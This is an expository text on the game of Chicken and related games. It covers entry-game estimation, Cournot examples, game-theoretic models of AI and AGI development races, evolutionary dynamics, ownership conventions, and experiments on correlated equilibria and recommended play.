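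Economists call this approach partial identification because it can yield a range instead of a single value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys how Tamer's 2003 article and a later one with Federico Ciliberto extended it to games. Leaving the choice of equilibrium open need not make estimates less precise. Tamer also found conditions under which a single value can be identified, and under those conditions an estimator that uses the multiplicity of equilibria is more efficient than the earlier methods. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) also treats the rule for selecting an equilibrium as unknown.

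These methods assume that firms play a pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, even the number of entrants is uncertain. With an entry cost of 5, it can be zero, one or two. *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation* (2026) allows all three equilibria and does not restrict which one firms play. Its method uses a series of finite linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem, to approximate the test of whether given profit figures fit the data. The approximation can be made as close as one likes.

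Another answer is to give each firm private information. In *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models with Endogenous Product Entry and Exit* (2023), each firm knows its own entry cost better than its rivals do, so it must weigh the chance that they will enter. Models without private information are a special case.

Private information about costs leaves only one equilibrium only if firms are uncertain enough about each other. In the shop example, suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6, independently of the other's, and only that firm knows it. In the symmetric equilibrium, a firm enters if its cost is below 5⅓, which happens two-thirds of the time. But there is also an equilibrium in which A always enters and B never does, because A makes a profit even at a cost of 6, while B would lose money even at a cost of 4. If costs range from 1 to 9 instead, only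 the symmetric equilibrium remains, and each firm enters 60% of the time.

### Strategic substitutes and the choice of strategies

The economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the term "strategic substitutes" in 1985. Actions are strategic substitutes if an increase in one player's action lowers the other's gain from increasing theirs. If it raises that gain, they are strategic complements.

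In a two-by-two game, actions are strategic substitutes if a player gains more by insisting against a yielder (T − R) than against an insister (P − S). In the Chicken example, these gains are 2 and −3. Every anti-coordination game has strategic substitutes, but some games with strategic substitutes are not anti-coordination games, because the gain from insisting can be smaller against an insister and still be positive.

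Two firms choosing how much to produce show the difference. Suppose that the price is 12 minus their total output, production costs nothing, and each firm can make either 3 or 5 units. If both make 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If one makes 5 instead, the price falls to 4, so that firm earns 20 and the other earns 12. If both make 5, the price is 2 and each earns 10.

| Quantities allowed | T | R | S | P | Gain from the larger quantity if the rival makes the smaller | Gain if the rival makes the larger | Game |
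|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | −2 | Chicken |
| 3 and 4 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Both rows describe the same market and differ only in the quantities the firms can choose, but the first game has two pure equilibria and the second has one.

If firms can choose any quantity, there is only one equilibrium. A firm that makes q against a rival's r earns q(12 − q − r), which is highest when q is (12 − r)/2. Both firms are at their best response only when each makes 4 and earns 16. If they can choose only 3 or 5, neither can make 4, so one ends up making 5 and the other 3. With a free choice, both would change their quantities, because the best response to 3 is 4.5 and to 5 is 3.5.

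More generally, if the smaller quantity is 3, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the larger is between 3 and 4.5, and Chicken when it is between 4.5 and 6. So when an analyst reduces a market to "low output" and "high output", the quantity chosen as "high" can determine whether the game is Chicken.

Other either-or choices come from the market itself. Suppose that producing anything in this market requires a factory that costs 20. A monopolist would make 6 units and earn 36, or 16 after paying for the factory. If two firms made 4 units each, each would earn 16, which is 4 less than its factory costs. There are now two pure equilibria, each with one firm in the market, even though firms can still choose any quantity. The fixed cost creates the anti-coordination game because it makes producing a small quantity unprofitable.

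### Races to develop a technology

In a technology race, each side can go faster by taking less care. Whether this is an anti-coordination game depends on the prize and on how the danger grows when a second side speeds up.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates at the expense of safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates,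 both countries lose c.

Accelerating is the insisting strategy, which gives these average payoffs:

- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by g = (1/2 − x)(A − B). T − R is g − c, and S − P is −g. Since g is positive, a country does best to accelerate if its rival does, so the game is never Chicken. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma if g exceeds c. If c is larger, it is a coordination game with the same payoff ordering as Stag Hunt, in which both countries accelerate or neither does.

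This result assumes that one accelerating country already brings the full expected harm. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one. If c₁ is the expected harm when one country accelerates and c₂ is the expected harm when both do, then T − R = g − c₁ and S − P = (c₂ − c₁) − g. Each country compares its gain in expected prize, g, with the expected harm that its own acceleration adds.

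| | Second accelerator adds less than g | Second accelerator adds more than g |
|---|---|---|
| **First accelerator adds less than g** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| **First accelerator adds more than g** | Stag Hunt | Concord (keeping to the baseline is dominant) |

In one example, a prize of 100 goes to whoever rushes alone and is split if both sides make the same choice. Rushing alone raises a side's share from 50 to 100, so g is 50. Each side loses 1,000 in a disaster, so each percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff by 10. There is no risk if neither side rushes.

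| Risk if one rushes | Risk if both rush | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 90 | 50 | −10 | 20 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1% | 10% | 90 | 50 | −10 | −50 | Chicken |
| 8% | 10% | 20 | 50 | −80 | −50 | Stag Hunt |
| 8% | 20% | 20 | 50 | −80 | −150 | Concord |

If the risk of disaster is 1% when one side rushes, the game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken once the risk when both rush passes 6%. A more dangerous race need not lead to more disasters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides rush and the risk is 3%. In a pure equilibrium of the Chicken game, only one side rushes, so the risk is 1%. In the mixed equilibrium, each side rushes half the time and the overall risk is again 3%.

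For the game to be Chicken, the second side to rush must add more danger than the first. If each rushing side had its own independent 1% chance of causing the disaster, the risk when both rushed would be 1.99%, so the second side would add slightly less than the first. No value of g could then make the game Chicken. Each side's rushing has to make the other's more dangerous, for example because each cuts more corners when it sees the other catching up.

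An older model leaves shared disasters out and gives a different game. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats an AI race as many rounds of safe or unsafe development, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) sets out the two-team version. In each round the teams share a benefit b in proportion to their speed. An unsafe team is s times as fast as a safe one, and a safe team pays a cost c for its precautions. The payoffs for one round are

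T = sb/(s + 1), P = b/2, R = b/2 − c, and S = b/(s + 1) − c.

Since s is greater than 1, these always have the Deadlock ordering, T > P > R > S. Being unsafe is the dominant strategy, and two unsafe teams do better in that round than two safe ones.

Any dilemma must come from the risk that builds up over the race. A 2026 experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used payoffs of 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, which the formulas give when b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Over a whole race, two teams that were always safe would average 59 each, while two that were always unsafe would average 68 times their chance of avoiding a disaster. Once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, both teams would do better by always being safe, although being unsafe still gives a higher payoff in each round.

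### Which game is the AI race?

Much of the public argument treats capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so does *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI systems behave in strategic situations with safety risks. It treats brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as Stag Hunt. But a capability race can involve all three problems at once, so knowing that a situation is a capability race is not enough to determine its payoffs.

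In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", their name for a game like Stag Hunt. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. States that care most about survival should then prefer to hold back if they can trust their rivals to do the same.

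A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a short calculation. Winning with a controllable AI is worth W, losing to one is worth −W, and an uncontrollable AI gives everyone −D. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A builder loses control with probability p, so building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. The game is a Stag Hunt if this value is negative, which happens when p is above W/(W + D), and a Prisoner's Dilemma if p is below that threshold. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%.

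The post replies to a claim by the commentator Hunter Ash that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. In the model, the threshold reaches 50% only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a side cannot lose if its rival holds back. Losing does matter to a side that expects its rival to build, so mutual building remains an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt.

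Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the two states to differ in capability. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to develop safely. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and call the harm from a catastrophe C. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if C is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, each wants to do whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the contest.

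If one state is far enough ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the other state raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%, and racing is its best choice for any C up to about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". One state races and the other pauses, as in a pure equilibrium of Chicken, but there is no second equilibrium with the roles reversed, because both states have a dominant strategy.

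None of these formulas produces Chicken. In the RAND model a second racer adds no danger, and in the LessWrong post only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues also make the danger depend on how careful the winner was. A state that expects its rival to race can therefore do little to prevent a catastrophe by holding back. The most extreme case is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where waiting has no effect on the chance of a global catastrophe, so the decision to go ahead doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

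This is a strong assumption, and relaxing it does not always lead to Chicken. According to the author's comment on the LessWrong post, if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause disaster, pausing could become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk. This corresponds to the Concord cell in the table, where the first builder adds more danger than the prize is worth. The game is Chicken only if building alone is fairly safe and building together is much less safe.

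Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and without complete domination g would be smaller. They also think that racing adds more risk than its supporters allow. Both points favour restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models risks that accumulate over a series of games and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Companies may find the pressure to race harder to escape. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a market above a critical size race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

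The case for Chicken is probably strongest if the main danger is war. If two states both rush, each may fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, and one may attack. If a state could rush alone without provoking such an attack, most of the danger would come from the second racer, and each state would have reason to hold back once it was sure the other would rush. But if the slower state would attack a lone leader to avoid domination, much of the danger would come from the first racer, and the game could be a Stag Hunt instead.

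## How populations, roles and shared signals settle who yields

The payoffs of symmetric Chicken do not determine who yields. Something else has to, and it may be as simple as who meets whom.

### One population or two

Suppose many drivers play Chicken with one another repeatedly and gradually move towards whichever strategy has the higher payoff. The replicator equation is a standard model of this process. A strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In biology this growth comes from reproduction, but people may imitate those who do well.

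If every driver meets every other and a share q insists, the average payoff is q times the payoff from insisting plus 1 − q times the payoff from yielding. Insisting therefore beats the average by 1 − q times its advantage over yielding. That advantage is 2 − 5q in the running example, so

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 5q).

The share of insisters rises when it is below 2/5 and falls when it is above. From any starting point except 0 and 1, the population ends up at 2/5, the probability of insisting in the mixed equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove, with a prize V and an injury cost C, insisting has an advantage of (V − Cq)/2. The equation becomes

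dq/dt = ½q(1 − q)(V − Cq),

and the stable share is V/C.

Now suppose there are two populations that meet only each other, such as northbound and eastbound drivers at a crossroads. The payoff from insisting in one population then depends on how many drivers insist in the other:

- dq₁/dt = q₁(1 − q₁)(2 − 5q₂)
- dq₂/dt = q₂(1 − q₂)(2 − 5q₁)

Both populations can stay with 2/5 of their drivers insisting, but a small disturbance is enough to make them diverge. If 41% of northbound drivers and 39% of eastbound drivers insist, northbound drivers do slightly better by insisting and eastbound drivers by yielding. As drivers switch to the better choice, the gap widens and both incentives grow stronger, until all northbound drivers insist and all eastbound drivers yield, which is a pure equilibrium.

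Let u₁ and u₂ be the small distances of the two shares from 2/5. Near that point, du₁/dt is about −1.2u₂ and du₂/dt is about −1.2u₁. The sum u₁ + u₂ therefore shrinks at a rate of about 1.2, while the difference u₁ − u₂ grows at the same rate. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because it attracts in one direction and repels in another. In Hawk-Dove the rate is (V/2)(1 − V/C). A single population has only one share, so no difference can grow and the point only attracts.

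Under the replicator equations, the population that starts with more insisters ends up insisting. Oprea and colleagues also consider a broader class of processes, in which the strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common, at any speed. For these, the starting point guarantees the outcome only if one population begins above the mixed-equilibrium share of insisters and the other below it.

Members of many real groups deal with both each other and outsiders. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk–dove games*, find three possible patterns in this case, one of which does not occur in the standard models. In the running example, the pattern depends on k, the share of a driver's meetings that are with their own group. If k is above 1/2, both groups settle with a share 2/5 of their members insisting, and if k is below 2/5,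 one group insists and the other yields. In between, everyone in one group yields, while a share 2/(5k) of the other insists, which is 89% when k is 0.45. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) call such states hybrid points and ran laboratory experiments on 48 variants of these coupled games, with results that largely agreed with the theory.

### Evolutionary stability

An evolutionarily stable strategy, an idea that Maynard Smith and Price introduced, is one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(x, y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. Then x is evolutionarily stable if one of these conditions holds for every other strategy y:

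1. E(x, x) > E(y, x).
2. E(x, x) = E(y, x) and E(x, y) > E(y, y).

A rare newcomer mostly meets players using x, so its success depends first on whether its strategy does better against x than x does against itself. If both strategies do equally well against x, the result depends on how each does in the occasional meetings with newcomers.

Neither pure strategy of Chicken is evolutionarily stable, because neither is a best response to itself. Insisting with probability 2/5 is stable. Every strategy averages 5.4 against it, so the second condition applies. Against a newcomer who insists with probability m, this mixed strategy earns 5(m − 2/5)² more than the newcomer earns against itself, which is positive for every m other than 2/5.

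This stability depends on people continuing to adjust. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, use a stricter test, which requires a prescribed strategy to remain a best response when the population differs slightly from the prediction. The mixed equilibrium fails, because if 41% of drivers insist, always yielding is better than mixing. A pure equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers their own strategy passes, because a small error does not reverse that preference. This is consistent with the replicator equation, since the incentive to abandon the mixture pushes the population back towards 2/5. But advice to insist two-fifths of the time would almost always be slightly wrong.

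### People who randomise or a blend of fixed types

When 40% of choices are to insist, all drivers may be randomising or, as in Osborne's interpretation, a fixed minority may always insist. The replicator equation for q is the same in both cases.

In simulations by Carl Bergstrom and Peter Godfrey-Smith in 1998, randomisers often took over but by no means always. One might expect them to take over almost surely in a large population, because luck keeps pushing the share of insisters in any finite population away from its equilibrium value, and randomisers do better than average whichever way it moves. When too many drivers insist, yielding has the higher payoff and a randomiser yields more often than the average driver, while the reverse holds when too few insist.

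Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) explain this result mathematically in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*. The randomisers gain only from chance fluctuations, which are smaller in a larger population. Chance can also eliminate them, but that effect weakens at the same rate, so the probability that they take over is almost the same in any large population.

Nunn and colleagues calculate it for Hawk-Dove with C = 2V, where randomisers insist half the time. If a share y of the population always yields, an equal share always insists and the rest randomise, the probability is

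1 − G(y)/G(½), where G(y) = 1 − (1 + y)e^(−y).

When randomisers start as one of three equally common types, they take over with probability 51%, compared with 33% if they had no advantage. A single randomiser who joins a large population of fixed types is about 1.7 times as likely to take over as a newcomer with no advantage. A few individuals of fixed types have practically no chance of displacing a population of randomisers. If these were the only possible types, we would expect randomisers to predominate in the long run.

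Fixed types can do better if mutation can produce any probability of insisting. Two types that both insist too rarely compete until one disappears, which takes time roughly proportional to population size. If one type insists too often and the other too rarely, they coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size, because whichever type becomes rare does better. Nunn and colleagues show that once some animals always insist, evolution pulls the others only weakly towards the equilibrium mixture, and a larger population does not strengthen the pull. A lasting mix of types can therefore arise by chance.

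### An experiment with one population and two

Oprea and colleagues compared one and two populations using the same people and payoffs. They set V at 12 and C at 18 and added 3 to every payoff, which gives T = 15, R = 9, S = 3 and P = 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each player insists with probability 2/3.

The experiment had eight sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz, seven with twelve students and one with ten. Each session had twenty two-minute periods. Students started with a strategy the computer chose at random and could switch at any time, while the screen continuously showed their earnings and the other players' average choice. Each student's payoff was an average over games with all the other students in ten periods, and over games with only the students in the other half of the group in the other ten. The instructions mentioned both arrangements but not which one was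 in force. Half the sessions used the arrangements in the opposite order.

The table compares the theory with the estimated behaviour at the end of a period. Efficiency is the total payoff as a percentage of the highest possible total. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when payoffs are equal.

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
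|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share insisting | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the two halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

With one population, the share of insisters reached about two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. Chance alone would produce the 21-point gap between the more and less insistent halves of such a small group. With two populations, the halves moved steadily apart, though on average one player in the insisting half and one or two in the yielding half were still playing the other strategy at the end. The separation is striking because, in the predicted equilibrium, a player in the yielding half earned only 3, while a player in the insisting half earned 15.

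The random starts let Oprea and colleagues test whether the initial state affects which half insists. In 19 periods, the start put one half above 2/3 and the other below it, as at the end of the previous period, and the same half insisted again in 17 of them. In another 20 periods, the start reversed the two halves' positions, and the previous outcome returned only 9 times. When both halves started on the same side of 2/3, the previous outcome usually returned whatever the start, so the students' past experience mattered too.

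In the one-population periods, only about 60% of students were playing the better-paid strategy at any moment. The others lost little, since the two strategies paid almost the same. In the two-population periods the figure rose to about 80%. The incentive was stronger in the insisting half, which may be why that half came closer to the prediction. The theory fit the first seconds of two-population periods less well, because insisting rose sharply before declining. Oprea and colleagues suggest that students were briefly pursuing vendettas.

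The experiment's *Online Appendices* (2023) show that about half the students spent at least 80% of a period on one strategy, usually insisting. Others changed strategy often, and in an average second about one student in ten switched. The mixed equilibrium therefore described the group much better than any one student.

Earlier experiments had found weaker separation. Oprea and colleagues recount the results of Daniel Friedman's *Equilibrium in evolutionary games* (1996), where players all chose at once for 10 to 16 rounds. With one population, play came within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven-eighths of cases. With two populations, it came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases and stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81%. John Van Huyck and colleagues ran a related three-strategy game for up to 70 rounds and found only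 weak evidence of convergence with two populations.

Play may need time to separate. In the rounds of Duffy and Feltovich's experiment without outside advice, people played the running example twenty times against changing opponents. In seven of the sixteen sessions, play was close to the mixed equilibrium after the first five rounds. In three it moved towards a pure equilibrium, and in the other six it leaned towards one without getting closer. Two minutes of continuous switching gives players far more chances to adjust than twenty rounds do, but even then the two halves had not fully separated.

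### Owners and intruders

The Santa Cruz students did not know that they belonged to two groups, so the groups could only come to play different strategies through trial and error. Players who can see a difference between themselves can use it at once to decide who yields. Biologists' usual example is a contest between the owner of a territory and an intruder. Ownership may decide who yields even if it changes nobody's payoffs, which makes it a role asymmetry.

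Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its contests, and the population follows the rule "insist as owner, yield as intruder". Maynard Smith called this rule "bourgeois". With the payoffs of the running example, an animal in this population would earn:

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist as owner, yield as intruder | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Always yield | 7 | 3 | 5 |
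| Insist with probability 2/5 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Always insist | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Yield as owner, insist as intruder | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

Any departure from the rule lowers an animal's payoff, so the rule meets the first condition for evolutionary stability. No animals fight, and the average payoff is higher than the 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium.

Once animals can recognise ownership, randomising is no longer evolutionarily stable. Every strategy averages 5.4 against randomisers, including the ownership rule. But newcomers who follow the ownership rule average 6 against each other, while randomisers average 4.8 against them.

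The reverse rule, under which intruders insist and owners yield, is just as stable, because swapping "owner" and "intruder" in both the columns and the strategies leaves every number in the table the same. Yet animals and people very rarely follow it. Maynard Smith's 1982 book mentions a possible exception, a Mexican spider that leaves its hiding place when another spider enters.

The table does not show that an intruder who wins under the reverse rule becomes an owner and must leave when the next intruder arrives, so no animal can keep a site for long. This harms the whole population, but does not in itself give an individual owner a reason to fight.

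A more promising explanation is that owners sometimes have a real advantage, such as knowing the ground. *Common Knowledge AND Global Games*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, uses the theory of global games to address why we see the ownership rule even where there is little or no such advantage. In these games, players have slightly inaccurate information about the payoffs.

We can apply it to the running example by raising the owner's payoff from a fight from 0 to d. If d is above 3, the owner insists whatever the intruder does. An intruder who estimates d at just under 3 yields, because d may actually be above 3. Owners with slightly lower estimates can expect this and insist, which makes intruders with still lower estimates yield, and so on.

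Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved in 1993 that this reasoning leads players to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games if the errors are small. The two products that determine risk dominance are 6 for the equilibrium where the owner insists and 6 − 2d for the reverse. The owner therefore insists whenever d is positive, even if the advantage is slight, provided that d could have been large enough to decide the outcome by itself. The argument is more convincing for people than for spiders, since it requires players to reason about what others believe.

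Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti tested the convention on people in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), a Hawk-Dove experiment that varied how players came to possess an asset. When possession helped players coordinate, it was always the possessor who insisted. Players coordinated best when the possessor had earned the asset. The basic model explains neither result, because in it the reverse rule would work just as well, and so would possession by luck.

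A role can also be arbitrary. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination, Co-operation and Perceptions of Fairness*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) randomly labelled half their players red and half blue, and a convention developed in which one colour did better than the other. Existing inequality may serve as a role too. In a two-population Hawk-Dove experiment, Bigoni and colleagues (2024) found that players reached an efficient outcome more often if they were already unequal.

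### Private recommendations

If each player is equally likely to get the better role, ownership works like the shared coin toss, which gave each driver an average payoff of 6. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that players can sometimes do better if each sees only part of the signal.

Suppose a mediator draws one of the four outcomes with publicly known probabilities, then privately tells each driver only whether to insist or yield. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each driver wants to follow every recommendation as long as the other does too. Let a be the probability that only A insists, b that only B insists, r that both yield and p that both insist.

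If the mediator tells A to insist, the other driver's recommendation is to yield with probability a/(a + p) and to insist with probability p/(a + p). Following the advice gives A an average of 9a/(a + p), and yielding instead gives (7a + 3p)/(a + p). A should therefore obey if 2a ≥ 3p. The same reasoning for the other recommendations gives four conditions in all:

- A obeys "insist" if 2a ≥ 3p.
- B obeys "insist" if 2b ≥ 3p.
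- A obeys "yield" if 3b ≥ 2r.
- B obeys "yield" if 3a ≥ 2r.

The coefficients 2 and 3 in the conditions are the differences T − R and S − P. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies all four conditions. In the mixed equilibrium, a and b are 0.24, r is 0.36 and p is 0.16, so each condition holds with equality.

Now suppose the mediator has three cards, "only A insists", "only B insists" and "both yield", and draws one at random. A driver told to insist knows that the other has been told to yield, so obeying gives 9 and disobeying 7. A driver told to yield does not know which of two cards the mediator drew. The other driver is equally likely to insist or yield, so obeying gives an average of 5 and disobeying 4.5. If both obey, each driver averages (9 + 3 + 7)/3, or 6⅓, which is more than with the coin toss.

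The secrecy is essential. If the drivers could see the card "both yield", each would want to insist.

Making mutual yielding more likely raises the average further, but if a and b are equal, the last two conditions limit r to 3/7, with a and b at 2/7 each. Each driver then averages 6 3/7, the most that a fair correlated equilibrium can give. If r were any higher, a driver told to yield would insist instead, because the other driver would be likely enough to yield.

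A correlated equilibrium can also leave both drivers worse off. Suppose a and b are 3/8 each, p is 1/4 and the mediator never tells both drivers to yield. All four conditions hold, but the drivers crash a quarter of the time and average only 4.5, less than in the mixed equilibrium. A driver told to insist faces a 40% chance that the other has been told the same, which leaves them indifferent between obeying and yielding. A driver told to yield knows that the other will insist. So neither gains by being the only one to disobey. They could also both ignore the mediator and play any equilibrium of the original game, since private advice doesn't help a driver if the other ignores theirs.

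Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players should be in a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator, as long as they start from the same beliefs about how likely each state of the world is. According to Duffy and Feltovich, Faruk Gul objected that it is hard to justify assuming shared beliefs without explaining how the players came to have them. A mediator who announces the probabilities gives the players those shared beliefs directly.

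### Whether people follow the advice

Duffy and Feltovich had 192 people, mainly students, play the running example for 40 rounds against changing opponents. In half the rounds, a computer gave each player a private recommendation. The players knew the probabilities and knew they could ignore the advice. Each session used one of four recommendation schemes.

| Scheme | Only A insists | Only B insists | Both yield | Both insist | Average payoff if everyone obeys |
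|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 6.33 |
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Bad | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 4.8 |
| Very good | 1/10 | 1/10 | 4/5 | 0 | 6.8 |

The first three are correlated equilibria. The "very good" scheme is not, because a player told to yield can be 89% sure that the other has also been told to yield, so insisting would earn 8 on average and yielding about 6.6. Duffy and Feltovich included this scheme to see whether people would follow any advice that could bring a high payoff, or try to please the experimenters.

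A player who ignored the advice and played the mixed equilibrium would by chance match 40% of recommendations to insist and 60% of recommendations to yield. The actual results follow.

| Scheme | Obeyed "insist" | Obeyed "yield" | Both insisted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| Good | 73.5% | 73.2% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 56.7% | 77.7% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
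| Bad | 47.7% | 63.1% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 51.1% | 60.8% | 16.9% | 5.35 |

People followed the good and Nash schemes well above the rates expected by chance, and the other two only slightly above. Under the very good scheme, obedience to "insist" fell to 23% in the last five rounds. Players were therefore considering whether the advice was worth following. But the gains were small, and average payoffs did not differ significantly between the schemes. Players earned less under the good scheme than under the Nash scheme, although they would have earned more under the good scheme if everyone had obeyed.

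How often players followed the advice helps explain why the bad scheme failed. A player told to insist should do so only if the other player's chance of insisting is below 40%. At the observed rates, that chance was about 40.5%, so following the advice made almost no difference to the player's expected payoff.

Under the Nash scheme, players seem to have been too timid. Those told to yield insisted only 22% of the time, so players told to insist could gain about 0.9 on average by obeying. They still yielded 43% of the time.

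Doubt about the other player also mattered in an earlier experiment, reported in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007). The game had payoffs of 48, 39, 9 and 3. Three-quarters of the time, the mediator told one player to insist and the other to yield. The rest of the time, it told both to yield. If everyone obeyed, each player would average 31.125, compared with 28.5 from tossing a coin to decide who yields and 21 in the mixed equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned much more than in the mixed equilibrium, but less than they could have under the scheme.

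Under this scheme, a player told to yield is indifferent between yielding and insisting, even if the other player is certain to obey. If the other player sometimes disobeys, and is equally likely to disobey either recommendation, the player told to yield does better by insisting, so even slight distrust is enough to undermine the scheme.

Cason and Sharma then had people play against robots that always followed the recommendations, and this time people followed them too. To check whether people did so only because they did not mind taking money from a robot, Cason and Sharma ran a version in which another person received the robot's earnings. People still followed the recommendations. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* therefore attributes the failure of recommendations between human players to uncertainty about what the other expects, rather than to feelings about the other's payoff.

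People can also design such schemes, though in Chicken they seldom find the best one. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, gave people five attempts to write recommendations for rational robots, which obeyed only if it was in their interest. In two versions of Chicken, 93% and 96% of people found a scheme that the robots would follow, but only 18% and 30% found the best fair one. In Battle of the Sexes, where a coin toss is best, 79% found the best fair scheme. In Chicken, people at first recommended mutual yielding too often for the robots to obey, and by their last attempt they mostly recommended it less often than the robots would have accepted.

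### Correlation without a mediator

Drivers who meet repeatedly might learn to coordinate through experience alone. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that a simple rule is enough. After each round, a player calculates their regret, which is how much more they would have earned on average by using the other strategy every time they used their current one. If the regret is positive, the player switches with a probability proportional to it. Otherwise, they keep their current strategy. If both players do this, the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria. The theorem does not establish which equilibrium they will approach, and it could be a pure equilibrium or a harmful one.

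In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) tested this with payoffs of 600, 500, 200 and 100. Pairs played together for 50 rounds, using a screen that helped them compare the two strategies. The "counterfactual" version showed what the other strategy would have earned in the same rounds, while the "average" version showed what each strategy had actually earned when the player used it. Some players saw little else, but others could also see their own payoff table and the other player's choices and earnings.

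The table covers the last 30 rounds. The final column gives the percentage of pairs whose average payoffs were possible in some correlated equilibrium. If average payoffs were spread evenly over all possible values, this percentage would be 27%.

| Information | Comparison shown | Both yielded | One yielded | Both insisted | Pairs consistent with correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
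| Low | Counterfactual | 7% | 85% | 7% | 57% |
| Low | Average | 39% | 49% | 12% | 36% |
| High | Counterfactual | 58% | 26% | 17% | 17% |
| High | Average | 44% | 34% | 23% | 28% |

With little information and counterfactual comparisons, pairs usually avoided both the crash and mutual yielding. Most did so by settling into one pure equilibrium, with the same player yielding throughout. These pairs coordinated without a mediator, but few found an arrangement like the three cards, which would have given both players a fair share.

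The low-information average version had overall outcome frequencies closest to those of the three cards, with a crash in only 12% of rounds and the other three outcomes fairly evenly balanced. This match comes partly from pooling different pairs, since in many pairs both players yielded nearly all the time.

With more information, mutual yielding became the most common outcome, although it is not a correlated equilibrium and either player could gain 100 in any round by insisting. These players faced the same partner for 50 rounds and could see what that partner did, so a player who insisted had to consider how the partner would respond in the next round.

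## Moving first, commitment and threats

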